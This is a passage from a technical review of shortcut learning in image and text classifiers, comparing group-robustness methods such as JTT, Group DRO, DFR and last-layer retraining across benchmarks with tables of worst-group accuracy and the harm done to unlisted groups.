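| 1 | 0.25% | 95% | 99.7% |
| 20 | 1.8% | 65% | 95% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 53% | 78% |
| 361 | 2.5% | 50% | 50% |

The last column matters most for the worst group. After upweighting, when the background and object indicate different classes, they no longer predict the label, because the two single-conflict cells have equal weight. But when they indicate the same class, that class is still correct for 95% of the weight at a factor of 20. A network can therefore keep following them whenever they agree, which fails on exactly the images that break both correlations.

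The factor of 100 that Li and colleagues used for JTT on this dataset would remove much of the correlation if the split were perfect, but removing all of it takes a factor of 361. The 780 minority images would then carry 97.5% of the weight, and a large network could easily memorise so few. Giving the four cells equal weight would take a factor of 19 for each single-conflict cell and 361 for the double-conflict cell, but a method that puts all three conflict cells in one minority can't weight them differently.

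### Fixing one shortcut and strengthening another

Real error sets are far from this ideal, and they tend to pick out one shortcut at a time. Li and colleagues found that methods which reduced a network's reliance on one shortcut often increased its reliance on the other. They called this the Whac-A-Mole dilemma, after the arcade game. Worst-group accuracy doesn't show it well, because it usually reflects only the double-conflict cell, so they report a gap for each cell, which is the accuracy there minus the accuracy on the training mix. Each figure is an average over six runs:

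| Method | Accuracy on training mix | Background gap | Object gap | Gap for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| JTT, first model after 1 epoch | 95.9% | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| JTT, first model after 2 epochs | 94.6% | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| EIIL, first model after 1 epoch | 95.5% | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| EIIL, first model after 2 epochs | 95.5% | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |
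| Group DRO, background labels only | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

When the first model was trained for one epoch (one pass through the training data), JTT and EIIL narrowed the background gap and widened the object gap. When it was trained for two, they did the opposite. Li and colleagues attribute this to the order in which an ordinary network learns the two cues. They compared the network's predictions with the background and the object on balanced validation images, where neither is related to the class. After one epoch, the predictions matched the background in 82.6% of images and the object in 60.6%, so the mistakes were mostly on images whose background conflicted with the class. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. The order of learning seems an incomplete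 explanation for the second epoch, because equal reliance on both cues should produce a mix of both kinds of mistake, yet the background gap grew well beyond that of ordinary training.

The runs that gave Group DRO labels for one shortcut are cleaner evidence because no groups had to be inferred. The four groups, defined by class and background, capture the background shortcut exactly, yet the object gap still more than doubled. This is unsurprising given the cell shares. Balancing the groups makes the background useless for prediction, but the object still matches the class in examples carrying 95% of the weight, so the object shortcut keeps its full strength.

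Accuracy in the double-conflict cell improved in every one of these runs, from about 28% with ordinary training to 56% with the first JTT run and 40% with Group DRO on background labels. So worst-group accuracy can improve even when the dilemma occurs. Accuracy falls in a cell where it used to be fairly high.

*Peel, Don't Whack* explains how this can happen with a linear model in which each feature contributes separately to the score of the correct class. A feature that matches the class with probability $\rho$ has a strength of

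$$s = \ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

which is about 2.9 for a shortcut at 95%. The strength counts towards the correct class when the feature matches it and against it when the feature conflicts. The model is right when the sum is positive. If the shape of the car were 90% reliable, with a strength of 2.2, then images in which the shape itself is not misleading would get these scores:

| Correlations broken | Both shortcuts in use | Background no longer used |
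|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8.1 | 5.1 |
| Background only | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| Object only | 2.2 | −0.7 |
| Both | −3.7 | −0.7 |

The classifier got images that break only the object correlation right because the background made up for the misleading object. Once the background shortcut is removed, it gets them wrong. Scores for images that break both correlations move closer to the correct answer, but the classifier still gets these images wrong. In this model, removing more shortcuts can only raise the lowest score, but it can also cause the classifier to misclassify particular groups it previously got right.

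The same pattern appeared in photographs. *Peel, Don't Whack* added a watermark to Waterbirds as a second shortcut, which matched the class in 90% of images. It then randomised one shortcut at a time by editing every training image. Randomising the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy on images where only the watermark conflicted with the class from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising the watermark raised worst-group accuracy to 85.8%, but lowered accuracy on images where only the background conflicted from 91.9% to 86.2%. Randomising both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. The losses were small next to the gains, and much smaller than those on UrbanCars in 2023. This may be partly because the edits remove a shortcut from the training data without discarding or overweighting any images.

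Several shortcuts also occur in data that wasn't designed to have them. Li and colleagues noticed that many pictures of cartons in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they put a similar watermark on all the test images, the accuracy of a common network fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The same data also contains texture and background shortcuts. The watermark caused a larger drop in accuracy with Learning from Failure, JTT and EIIL than with ordinary training. The difference was only about one point for the first two, but EIIL increased the drop from 25.4 to 33.5 points.

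### The 2026 comparison

*Peel, Don't Whack* also compares existing methods on a rebuilt UrbanCars. It includes SPARE, which clusters a network's early outputs within each class, and ShortcutProbe, which refits the final layer to depend less on features linked to the network's mistakes. The results are averages over three runs:

| Method | Group labels used | Background gap | Object gap | Gap for both | Worst-group accuracy |
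|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | −8.3 | −10.1 | −61.4 | 20.0% |
| EIIL | None | −7.2 | −10.1 | −55.9 | 25.1% |
| SPARE, shared optimiser | None | −8.4 | −8.7 | −59.1 | 22.9% |
| SPARE, its own optimiser | None | −7.3 | −6.1 | −45.4 | 32.3% |
| JTT | Validation | −1.2 | −16.4 | −16.5 | 71.2% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | −6.8 | −4.3 | −10.7 | 80.5% |
| DFR | Validation | −4.8 | −3.4 | −3.6 | 86.9% |
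| ShortcutProbe | None | −3.1 | −3.3 | −2.9 | 88.5% |

EIIL and SPARE hardly improved on ordinary training, while ShortcutProbe did better than Group DRO with complete labels. The design of the comparison supports only part of the conclusion that grouping fails with two shortcuts while correcting errors directly succeeds.

EIIL and SPARE also helped little on ordinary Waterbirds, which has only one shortcut. EIIL reached 76.8% and SPARE at most 76.4%, compared with 74.1% for ordinary training. Something other than the second shortcut must therefore be limiting them, most likely the training setup. All methods started from the same pretrained network and trained for the same number of steps, the baselines' settings were not tuned, and methods without group labels used the network from the last epoch. SPARE had no published code, so the experimenters wrote their own version. They found that,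 with the shared optimiser, the early outputs on Waterbirds did not separate the minority groups at all. SPARE can form up to six clusters per class, so a limit of two groups doesn't explain its result either.

Li and colleagues provide a more direct check on EIIL. They also took the first model from the first epoch, but used validation labels for both shortcuts to choose when to stop training the final model. EIIL then gained 22 points over ordinary training on the double-conflict cell, versus 5 in the 2026 comparison. The labels probably account for some of that difference, although the training lengths also differed. Labels probably also contributed to JTT's 71.2%, which comes from a run with labelled validation data. JTT closed the background gap but, even with this help, widened the object gap from 10.1 to 16.4 points.

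ShortcutProbe had a different advantage. It refits the final layer on held-out images, and the UrbanCars validation set has 125 images for each combination of class, background and object, so neither shortcut predicts the class there. ShortcutProbe needs no group labels itself, but building that balanced set required the equivalent of group labels. DFR fits its final layer on the same images, and its group balancing has no effect because the groups are already equal in size. A plain refit on the validation set, using only class labels, would presumably come close to DFR's 86.9%, so ShortcutProbe's 88.5% is weak evidence of how well it identifies shortcuts.

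DFR's results show the value of the balanced images. In the 2023 experiments, Li and colleagues used DFR to refit the model's final layer on a balanced sample of the training set. The smallest group has 10 images, so the sample had only 80. Accuracy on the double-conflict cell was about 45%, even with labels for both shortcuts. In 2026, accuracy on that cell was about 91% with the balanced validation set.

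Balanced data do not fully explain ShortcutProbe's results, however. On CelebA, whose validation set is skewed in much the same way as its training set, ShortcutProbe raised worst-group accuracy from 44.8% to 82.4%. On Spawrious, where classes are tied to locations, the held-out images were a random part of the training set. ShortcutProbe did not change worst-group accuracy on one version of that dataset and slightly lowered it on the other.

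### Dilution, memorisation and merging

A two-way split can miss the worst group in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

The UrbanCars calculation shows *dilution*. The group is in the inferred minority, but examples with milder problems greatly outnumber it, so most of the extra weight goes to them. This can also happen with one shortcut. Kumar's blur test on Waterbirds flagged about 130 landbirds on water, but also about 255 landbirds on land because that group is so large, so two thirds of the inferred landbird minority came from the majority group. Among the 76 flagged waterbirds, about half had conflicting backgrounds. Retraining brought accuracy on waterbirds on land most of the way to the result with true labels, but accuracy on landbirds on water rose only from 77.8% to 81.0%, compared with 89.7% with true labels. This is consistent with the greater dilution among landbirds,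 but it is a single run.

*Memorisation* removes the group from the error set altogether, because the first model has already fitted its few images. In the supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li and colleagues tried JTT on UrbanCars with first models trained for 40, 50 and 60 epochs, the range that works on Waterbirds. The gap for the double-conflict cell was 69.3, 67.9 and 70.5 points, against 69.2 for ordinary training. A nearly empty error set would be expected to produce this result. The number of epochs doesn't transfer between datasets partly because the original JTT schedule for Waterbirds used a learning rate a hundred times lower and a much stronger penalty on large weights, both of which delay memorisation.

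Pezeshki and colleagues and AFR both use mistakes on held-out data, which avoids the problem of memorisation. However, most of these mistakes would still come from the milder cells, so the worst group's mistakes would still be diluted.

*Merging* puts two groups that need opposite corrections into one minority. In UrbanCars, an image that breaks only the background correlation is a reason to rely less on the background and more on the object, while an image that breaks only the object correlation is a reason to do the reverse. Even when the minority is inferred perfectly, the background matches the class in 49% of its images, and so does the object. The minority as a whole therefore provides no evidence that either shortcut is usually misleading, whereas in a single-shortcut minority the shortcut is wrong in every image.

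Li and colleagues tried to train one biased network for each shortcut by adding a second biased network to Learning from Failure. All three gaps ended up slightly larger than with ordinary training. Li and colleagues don't explain why, but this design doesn't necessarily make the two networks learn different shortcuts.

A two-way split can also put groups together that fail for unrelated reasons. *Discover and Mitigate Multiple Biased Subgroups in Image Classifiers*, by Zhang, Feng and colleagues, gives an example from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images. Its "aquatic mammals" class consists of beavers, dolphins, otters, seals and whales. A network got 54.6% of the class right, but only 34% of the beavers and 37% of the whales, so the other three animals must have averaged about 67%. An earlier method looked for a single direction in feature space that separates correct from incorrect predictions.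 One end corresponded to dolphins and otters, but the other, "failing" end represented neither beavers nor whales well. A method that adds training images resembling the failing end would therefore have little chance of finding more of either animal. Nobody has shown that a shortcut is responsible for these errors, and the two animals may just be hard to recognise in small pictures.

Giving the minority more weight can reduce the effect of dilution, at least when the split is accurate. It doesn't help a group that the first model has memorised, because the split leaves that group out of the minority. Addressing merging requires a finer division or a correction that doesn't depend on groups.

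### When two groups per class are enough

With one binary shortcut, a correct two-way split within each class recovers every group. Splitting within classes matters because a pooled minority for Waterbirds would contain 184 landbirds and 56 waterbirds, so weighting it as a unit would favour the landbirds about three to one.

In the enrichment formula of Garg and colleagues, the error set matches the conflicting examples exactly when $e$ is zero. UrbanCars doesn't fit the formula for any value of $e$, because its four cells have error rates of about 0.4%, 10%, 12% and 63%. A single split into low and high error has to put each of the two middle cells in one group or the other.

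A two-way split also works only if the shortcut is strong enough. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) assigns an example to the minority of its class when its features lie closer to the centre of another class than to the centre of its own. It includes a proof that this separates majority from minority if the spurious feature is strong enough, and the method skips classes where one side of the split is empty. With two shortcuts of similar strength, an image that breaks only one would probably stay closer to its own class's centre and be assigned to the majority, because the other shortcut and the real features both place it there.

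Even in the favourable case, inferred groups are not always interchangeable with true ones. XRM reached 88.1% on Waterbirds with Group DRO as the second stage. When Pezeshki and colleagues instead weighted the same inferred groups equally, worst-group accuracy was 82.0%, and when they cut the groups down to equal size, it was 77.7%. With human labels, all three procedures scored about 87%. Group DRO may be less sensitive to errors in the groups because its weights depend on losses rather than group sizes.

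A two-way split can still work when a model relies on more than one shortcut. In the linear model of *Peel, Don't Whack*, every group is classified correctly once the real features are stronger than all the remaining shortcuts combined, so dealing with the strongest shortcut can be enough. On the Waterbirds version with a watermark, the network relied much more on the background than on the watermark, and randomising the background alone brought worst-group accuracy to 93.4%. *MiMu* (2025) also found that networks depended heavily on backgrounds and less on watermarks, in images where the watermarks varied in font, size and position.

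In UrbanCars the two shortcuts are about equally strong, and their position and size are fixed, as *MiMu* points out. Swapping the background changed the ordinary network's output by about 5.0 on average, and swapping the object changed it by about 4.5. A split that removed either shortcut would therefore leave the network with another about as strong.

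## Which groups retraining harms

Giving part of the data more weight leaves less for the rest, so retraining can lower accuracy on groups that the first model handled well. Both the weights and the refit itself contribute to this effect. Plain retraining, which uses no weights, isolates the effect of the refit.

### Plain and class-balanced retraining

In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) refitted the last layer of a trained network on half of the validation set. They tested two versions that use no group labels. One uses the held-out data unchanged, and the other samples each class equally often. They compared these with DFR, which balances the groups, and with ordinary class-balanced training on the combined training and held-out data.

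They used two text datasets besides Waterbirds and CelebA. In CivilComments the task is to recognise toxic comments, and the shortcut is the mention of a demographic identity. In MultiNLI the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. The shortcut there is negation, which is most common in contradictions. Worst-group accuracy was as follows:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
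|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced ordinary training | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Plain retraining | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Class-balanced retraining | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| DFR | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Plain retraining beat class-balanced ordinary training only on Waterbirds, where the validation set has balanced backgrounds. Adding class balancing to retraining raised its results by 32 points on CelebA and 23 on CivilComments. It made no difference on MultiNLI, where both versions of retraining stayed more than four points below ordinary training.

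LaBonte and colleagues also tried class-balanced retraining without a separate validation set, training the network on 95% of the data and refitting its last layer on the other 5%. On every dataset except MultiNLI, this beat ordinary class-balanced training on all the data, by up to 17 points. They called the gain a "free lunch" but did not establish its cause, because the 5% is just as unbalanced as the rest.

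In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested an explanation based on *neural collapse*, a state late in training in which a network gives all training examples of a class nearly the same features. Those features would lie close to the average of the largest group, which could bias the last layer. Held-out examples do not collapse this way, so refitting the last layer on them might find a fairer boundary, the one with the widest margin between the classes.

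Hill and colleagues found evidence against this. Under collapse, the ratio of feature spread within classes to spread between classes approaches zero, but it did not do so on any of the four datasets, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The refitted layers had also not reached the widest-margin boundary after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's smallest margin predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations below 0.3 on Waterbirds and CivilComments and around 0.5 on CelebA.

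They then varied the group balance directly. Within each class, they set the minority group to between 5% and 100% of the size of the majority group, separately for the first training and for the refit, while keeping the amount of data constant. Refitting tended to help only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data, and it did harm when they were worse balanced. Its worst-group accuracy also followed that of ordinary training at the same balance, with an average correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. (The pattern was less steady on CelebA, where one setting gave a correlation of 0.35.)

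When Hill and colleagues did not balance the classes in either training or retraining, refitting the last layer lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within one standard deviation of ordinary training on all four datasets. They attribute the commonly reported gains from retraining "even on unbalanced data" mainly to class balancing, which also makes the group sizes more equal. The gains also came partly from a baseline that can get worse during training. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy can fall a lot as ordinary training with class-balanced sampling continues, and refitting the last layer recovers it.

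How far class balancing evens out the groups depends on the dataset. The validation counts that LaBonte and colleagues give allow a rough calculation for one low-accuracy group in each:

| Dataset | Group | Share of held-out data | Share after class balancing | Share after group balancing | Class-balanced retraining relative to DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 11% | 25% | 25% | +0.2 points |
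| CivilComments | Toxic, mentions an identity | 6.5% | 29% | 25% | −1.4 points |
| MultiNLI | Sentence that follows, with negation | 0.7% | 0.7% | 17% | −6.1 points |
| CelebA | Blond men | 0.9% | 3.0% | 25% | −13.3 points |

Class balancing comes close to DFR where it produces nearly equal groups. On CelebA it triples the share of blond men, but blond women still outnumber them sixteen to one. The classes in MultiNLI are already equal in size, so class balancing changes nothing there. LaBonte and colleagues suspect that ordinary training on MultiNLI is limited more by a lack of data than by bias. If so, holding data out for a refit would hurt more than it helps.

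Much of the benefit doesn't require perfect group balance. Another experiment replaced some of the worst-group examples in a group-balanced set with other examples of the same class. On average over the four datasets, keeping a quarter of the original worst-group examples gave 67% of the gain over ordinary training without class balancing.

### Gains and losses outside the worst group

A rise in worst-group accuracy doesn't show how accuracy changed for the other groups. Hill and colleagues report accuracy for the worst group and the average, but not for each group before and after the refit. LaBonte and colleagues report only the worst group in their main results. The average at least helps indicate which groups lose accuracy.

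In the original DFR experiment on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose by 18 points and average accuracy fell by about four. If that average weights groups by their training shares, the two conflicting groups make up only 5% of it. Even a gain of 18 points in both would add less than one point to the average, so the aligned groups must have lost four to five points.

Averages are also available for class-balanced retraining. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, included it as a baseline, with settings chosen without group labels:

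| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, retrained | Average, ordinary training | Average, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 76.3% | 84.1% | 89.2% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 69.6% | 95.0% | 94.1% |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 67.8% | 85.4% | 82.7% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 65.4% | 81.0% | 80.2% |
| CheXpert | 41.7% | 74.6% | 88.6% | 79.3% |

CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays in which one class is much rarer than the other. Worst-group accuracy rose 33 points while average accuracy fell nine, so a large part of the common class probably lost accuracy. *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) reports a similar result on ISIC, a set of skin images in which 12% show cancer. Refitting the last layer on a class-balanced sample raised worst-group accuracy from 34.4% to 48.8% and lowered the average from 86.9% to 74.1%.

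Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, work out this exchange between classes mathematically. They model the features of each class as a bell-shaped cloud and refit a linear layer with a weight $\rho$ on the rarer class. Let $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ be the shares of the rarer and the commoner class, and let $\delta$ be the number of features divided by the number of retraining examples. With a squared loss, both classes have the same error when

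$$\rho = \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+ - \delta}$$

The first term is the usual correction, the ratio of the class sizes. The second makes the weight larger when examples are scarce. Suppose that the rarer class has 20% of the examples, that there are five examples per feature, and that the centre of each cloud lies two standard deviations from the midpoint. The usual weight would be 4, but equal errors require 7. By their formulas, the results are:

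| | Error in rarer class | Error in commoner class | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 9.4% | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| Weight of 7 | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |

The rarer class gains about four points and the more common class loses about four, but the more common class has four times as many examples. If $\delta$ exceeds $2\pi_+$, no weight makes the errors equal. Here, $\delta$ would exceed that threshold if the rarer class had only 5% of the examples.

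This analysis covers classes, but groups within a class can still fare differently. For example, giving the blond-hair class more weight should favour both blond women and blond men, but it does little to stop the model from using gender.

### Groups missing from the list

Group labels do not rule out harm if the list of groups is incomplete. Suppose that three groups make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the data, and that training can only produce one of two models. Their risks, meaning their average losses, are:

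| | Group 1 (60%) | Group 2 (30%) | Group 3 (10%) | Average risk | Highest risk in groups 1 and 2 | Highest risk in all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.135 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Model B | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.166 | 0.14 | 0.40 |

Ordinary training selects model A, which has the lower average risk. Group DRO over the first two groups selects model B, which lowers group 2's risk from 0.20 to 0.14 but raises group 3's from 0.15 to 0.40. With all three groups on the list, Group DRO would also have selected model A.

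Gourabathina and colleagues prove that any population of two or more groups contains at least one group whose omission from the list has one of two consequences. Either the model from ordinary training is also optimal for the incomplete list, or some model that is optimal for the incomplete list has a higher risk on the omitted group than the ordinarily trained model does.

The proof uses the fact that ordinary training minimises the average risk, so any model with different group risks must do worse than ordinary training on at least one group. Suppose Group DRO with the full list gives such a model, and we then leave out a group on which it does worse. If the highest risk among the remaining groups can now fall, the omitted group's risk must be at least the old maximum, since otherwise the new model would beat the full-list solution on the full list. That is higher than the group's risk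 under ordinary training. If the highest risk can't fall, the full-list solution remains optimal for the shorter list, and it already does worse than ordinary training on the omitted group. A similar argument covers the case where the full list gives the same group risks as ordinary training.

The proposition is an existence result, and it is weaker than the example might suggest. It doesn't imply that omitting any particular group does harm, and the first of its two consequences involves no harm. In the example, model A is still optimal when group 1 or group 2 is left out, which is enough to satisfy the proposition, so the damage to group 3 doesn't follow from it. The proposition also doesn't give the size of any harm, and it concerns models that minimise the true risk exactly, which a network trained on limited data does not do.

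Gourabathina and colleagues also ran a simulation with one to four known groups and one unknown group. One feature agrees with the label in the unknown group and contradicts it in the known groups, and a second feature does the reverse. In all twelve settings, Group DRO was 6 to 40 points less accurate than ordinary training on the unknown group. With two known groups, each five times the size of the unknown group, accuracy on the unknown group was 82.3% after ordinary training and 42.2% after Group DRO.

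However, they had built the conflict between the groups into the data, and their version of Group DRO gave the unknown group no weight, so the comparison is between training with that group and training without it. A two-way split puts every example in one part or the other, so a latent group shares the weight of whichever part it falls into and rarely gets no weight, though it may get too little.

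Their results on real data are less alarming. On CivilComments, they gave Group DRO labels for one identity at a time and tested it on all eight. Worst-group accuracy was 66.7% with labels for mentions of Black people, 62.9% with labels for LGBTQ people and 63.3% with labels for Muslims, compared with 48.0% for ordinary training. On CheXpert, worst-group accuracy over all combinations of diagnosis, race and gender was 69.6% with labels for race alone and 70.0% with labels for gender alone, compared with 41.7% for ordinary training. Incomplete labels therefore raised worst-group accuracy substantially, although some other omitted group may have lost accuracy.

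Class imbalance probably explains most of this. Each group combined an identity with a class, so Group DRO could raise the weight of the rarer class even when the identity was irrelevant. In the same experiments, class-balanced retraining did about as well as Group DRO, scoring about 71% on CheXpert and 62% to 63% on CivilComments.

### Grouping by an attribute that shows a disparity

People often choose groups because a model visibly does worse on one of them. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, tested whether this is a good reason. They took the idea from a chest X-ray model that was more accurate for one sex than the other, where balancing the training data by sex had not helped. Later work found that the model used chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and that these appeared at different rates in men's and women's images.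 Once the test data were balanced for these objects, the model did equally well for both sexes.

Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation with a class $Y$, a shortcut $A$ and a second attribute $S$, each with two values, which gives eight cells. The shortcut matches the class in 95% of examples with $S = 0$ and in 80% of examples with $S = 1$. $S$ itself is unrelated to the class. A model that follows the shortcut will therefore be more accurate on $S = 0$ than on $S = 1$ while the correlation holds. In the test data, all eight cells are the same size, so the shortcut does not help predict the class.

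| Dataset | Class | Shortcut $A$ | Attribute $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Even or odd | Background colour | Digit colour |
| CheXpert | Fluid around the lungs | Pacemaker | Sex |
| CelebA | Blond hair | Gender | Smiling |
| CivilComments | Toxicity | Mention of gender | Mention of religion |

After ordinary training, accuracy was 9 points (CelebA) to 25 points (MNIST) lower on the test data than on validation data with the original correlation. On the validation data, the gap between the two $S$ groups was larger than the gap between the two $A$ groups in every dataset (9.5 points against 1.6 on CivilComments), so anyone who chose the attribute with the larger gap would have chosen the wrong one.

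They then applied four methods that use group labels. Group DRO and balanced resampling change the weight of each group. A third method gives each group its own final layer, and a fourth makes the features of different groups more alike. They tested the two weighting methods with 15 groupings and the other two with 12. The groupings included single attributes, combinations of attributes, an aligned/conflicting split, random groups, and class-by-shortcut groups with up to half of the labels wrong. Each result is the average of three runs.

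Grouping by $S$ harmed generalisation in 10 of the 16 combinations of method and dataset. The paper reports no effect in four more and does not explain the other two. Generalisation was measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The largest drop was 0.14 AUC on MNIST, with the method that makes features more alike.

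For the two weighting methods, Alloula and colleagues also report accuracy on the two $S$ groups, averaged over the four datasets:

| Grouping | Divergence from the test data | Accuracy on the worse $S$ group | Gap between $S$ groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 0.527 | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| $S$ | 0.527 | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Class and $S$ | 0.527 | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Random | 0.527 | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
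| Aligned/conflicting | 0.113 | 77.2% | 4.0 points |
| Class and $A$ | 0.113 | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| All eight cells | 0 | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Grouping by $S$ didn't even help the $S$ groups, while grouping by class and shortcut raised accuracy on both $S$ groups. But the loss from grouping by $S$ is only about a point, which is smaller than the variation between runs, and random groups did just as badly. Much of the harm may therefore come from using these methods with uninformative groups, whatever the attribute.

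The divergence in the table measures how close a grouping can bring the training data to the test data. If $p_j$ is the share of the total weight in cell $j$, the printed figures match

$$D = \sum_{j=1}^{8} \frac{1}{8}\,\ln\frac{1/8}{p_j}$$

which is zero when all cells have equal weight. (The paper's own formula has the two distributions the other way round, which would give 0.344 for the training data.) The training shares are 23.75%, 1.25%, 20% and 5%, each occurring once per class, and these give 0.527. The two $S$ groups are already equal in size, so balancing them changes nothing. The same holds for the two classes and the two values of $A$.

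Balancing the class-by-shortcut groups raises the conflicting examples' share of the weight from 12.5% to 50%, so the shortcut no longer predicts the class overall. But four fifths of the conflicting examples have $S = 1$. This remaining imbalance accounts for the 0.113, and only weights on all eight cells can remove it.

Across the groupings, the absolute correlation between the divergence and test performance was between 0.73 and 0.97. Most groupings have a divergence of either 0.527 or about 0.113, so the correlation mainly reflects the difference between groupings that involve the shortcut and groupings that don't. Alloula and colleagues acknowledge that calculating the divergence requires knowing all the relevant attributes and how the test data will differ, which is rarely possible.

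The same experiments are good evidence for two-way splits. Dividing the data into aligned and conflicting examples did almost as well as using class-by-shortcut groups (77.2% against 77.9%), and using all eight cells added little more. This makes sense because a single shortcut caused the errors. The two classes were also equal in size and had equally strong correlations, so pooling their minority examples lost nothing. The split also came from true labels, so it had none of the mistakes that an inferred split would contain.

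With two shortcuts like those in UrbanCars, the divergence from equal cells starts at 1.66, and even a perfect split into aligned and conflicting examples can reduce it only to 0.45. That is four times the divergence left after the split in these experiments, and not far below their starting value of 0.527.

Accuracy on the worse $S$ group was 74.1% when half of the class-by-shortcut labels were replaced at random, still above ordinary training. Randomly splitting each class-by-shortcut group in two made almost no difference. But random errors are a mild test, because errors in inferring groups tend to concentrate in particular groups, such as the waterbirds on water in JTT's error set.

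Alloula and colleagues also ran JTT and chose its settings using different groupings of the validation data. Without any validation groups, JTT did much better than ordinary training on MNIST but not on CheXpert or CivilComments. Finer groups did not always help. On CheXpert, JTT had an AUC of 0.791 when they chose settings by the $S$ groups or the class-by-shortcut groups, but only 0.682 when they used all eight cells, which was worse than the 0.740 for ordinary training. The dataset has 3,225 images, so the rarest cells contain about 40 at most. Only a few of those would be in the validation set, and choosing settings by accuracy on so few images is close to choosing at random.

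### Unlabelled attributes in CelebA

Le and colleagues used CelebA to test how the methods affect groups defined by unlabelled attributes. They kept gender as the labelled attribute but also scored the methods on five others: no beard, youth, heavy make-up, lipstick and pale skin. For each attribute, they measured accuracy on the group with the fewest training examples. This is more useful than worst-group accuracy for detecting harm because the smallest group stays the same, while the worst group can change between methods. They also compared accuracy on the official test set with accuracy on a sample in which the attribute is uncorrelated with hair colour.

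They report that their own method, PRUSC, which uses no group labels, gave the largest improvement across the attributes. It is unclear how hard this test is for methods given only gender labels. Beards, make-up and lipstick are closely related to gender, so correcting for gender should partly correct for them too. The lipstick labels that Sagawa and colleagues used in place of gender probably worked for the same reason. Youth and pale skin are probably better tests of an omitted attribute.

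### JTT and AFR on clinical data

The most dramatic losses come from GRACE, a registry of patients admitted to hospital with acute coronary syndrome. The task is to predict death in hospital. Gourabathina and colleagues defined four groups by age and sex, and measured how JTT and AFR did with and without group labels for tuning:

| Method | Worst group, no group labels | Average, no group labels | Worst group, tuned with group labels |
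|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.3% | 95.1% | 93.3% |
| JTT | 67.2% | 74.7% | 90.2% |
| AFR | 52.7% | 58.5% | 87.6% |

Both methods did worse than ordinary training, by 26 and 41 points without group labels. These drops don't show that the methods improved accuracy on one latent group at the expense of another. Only 3.9% of the test patients died, so predicting survival for everyone would give an average accuracy of 96.1%, higher than any method in the table. The groups combine patients who died with patients who survived, so predicting survival can raise worst-group accuracy too.

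AFR was wrong about 41.5% of the patients. Even if it missed every death, at least 37% of all patients must have been survivors whom it predicted would die, and for JTT at least 21%. When Gourabathina and colleagues had no group labels, they chose the settings by accuracy on the worse of the two classes, which could easily explain these false alarms. That rule favours models that detect more deaths even if they raise more false alarms, and AFR's weights already balance the classes. The two methods may well have detected more deaths than ordinary training did, but we can't tell from accuracy by age and sex.

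CelebA is better evidence of harm, because its groups do separate the classes. In the same comparison, JTT without group labels lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 57.6% with ordinary training to 48.3%, while raising average accuracy from 95.0% to 95.9%. Le and colleagues found a similar failure on Waterbirds with DCWP, which uses a first model's mistakes to decide which of the network's connections to keep. Without group labels, DCWP scored 66.4% on the worst group, compared with 74.9% for ordinary training, and its average accuracy was also nine points lower.

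## Clustering a model's features into more than two groups

A method can give a rare group its own weight only if it first separates that group from the others. Clustering is a natural way to try this, because it puts together examples that a network represents similarly and can produce any number of groups. But whether balancing those groups helps or hurts depends on assumptions that nobody can check from the images and class labels alone.

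### What pooled data leave open

XRM did harm on digits when colour was the reliable feature and shape the shortcut. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, had already shown that every method which gets only inputs and labels faces this problem. They call a feature *invariant* if it directly causes the label, so that its relation to the label is the same in every environment. They then describe two ways of producing a dataset from two environments of equal size:

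| | How often shape matches the label | How often colour matches the label |
|---|---|---|
| Shape is invariant | 75% and 75% | 80% and 90% |
| Colour is invariant | 80% and 70% | 85% and 85% |

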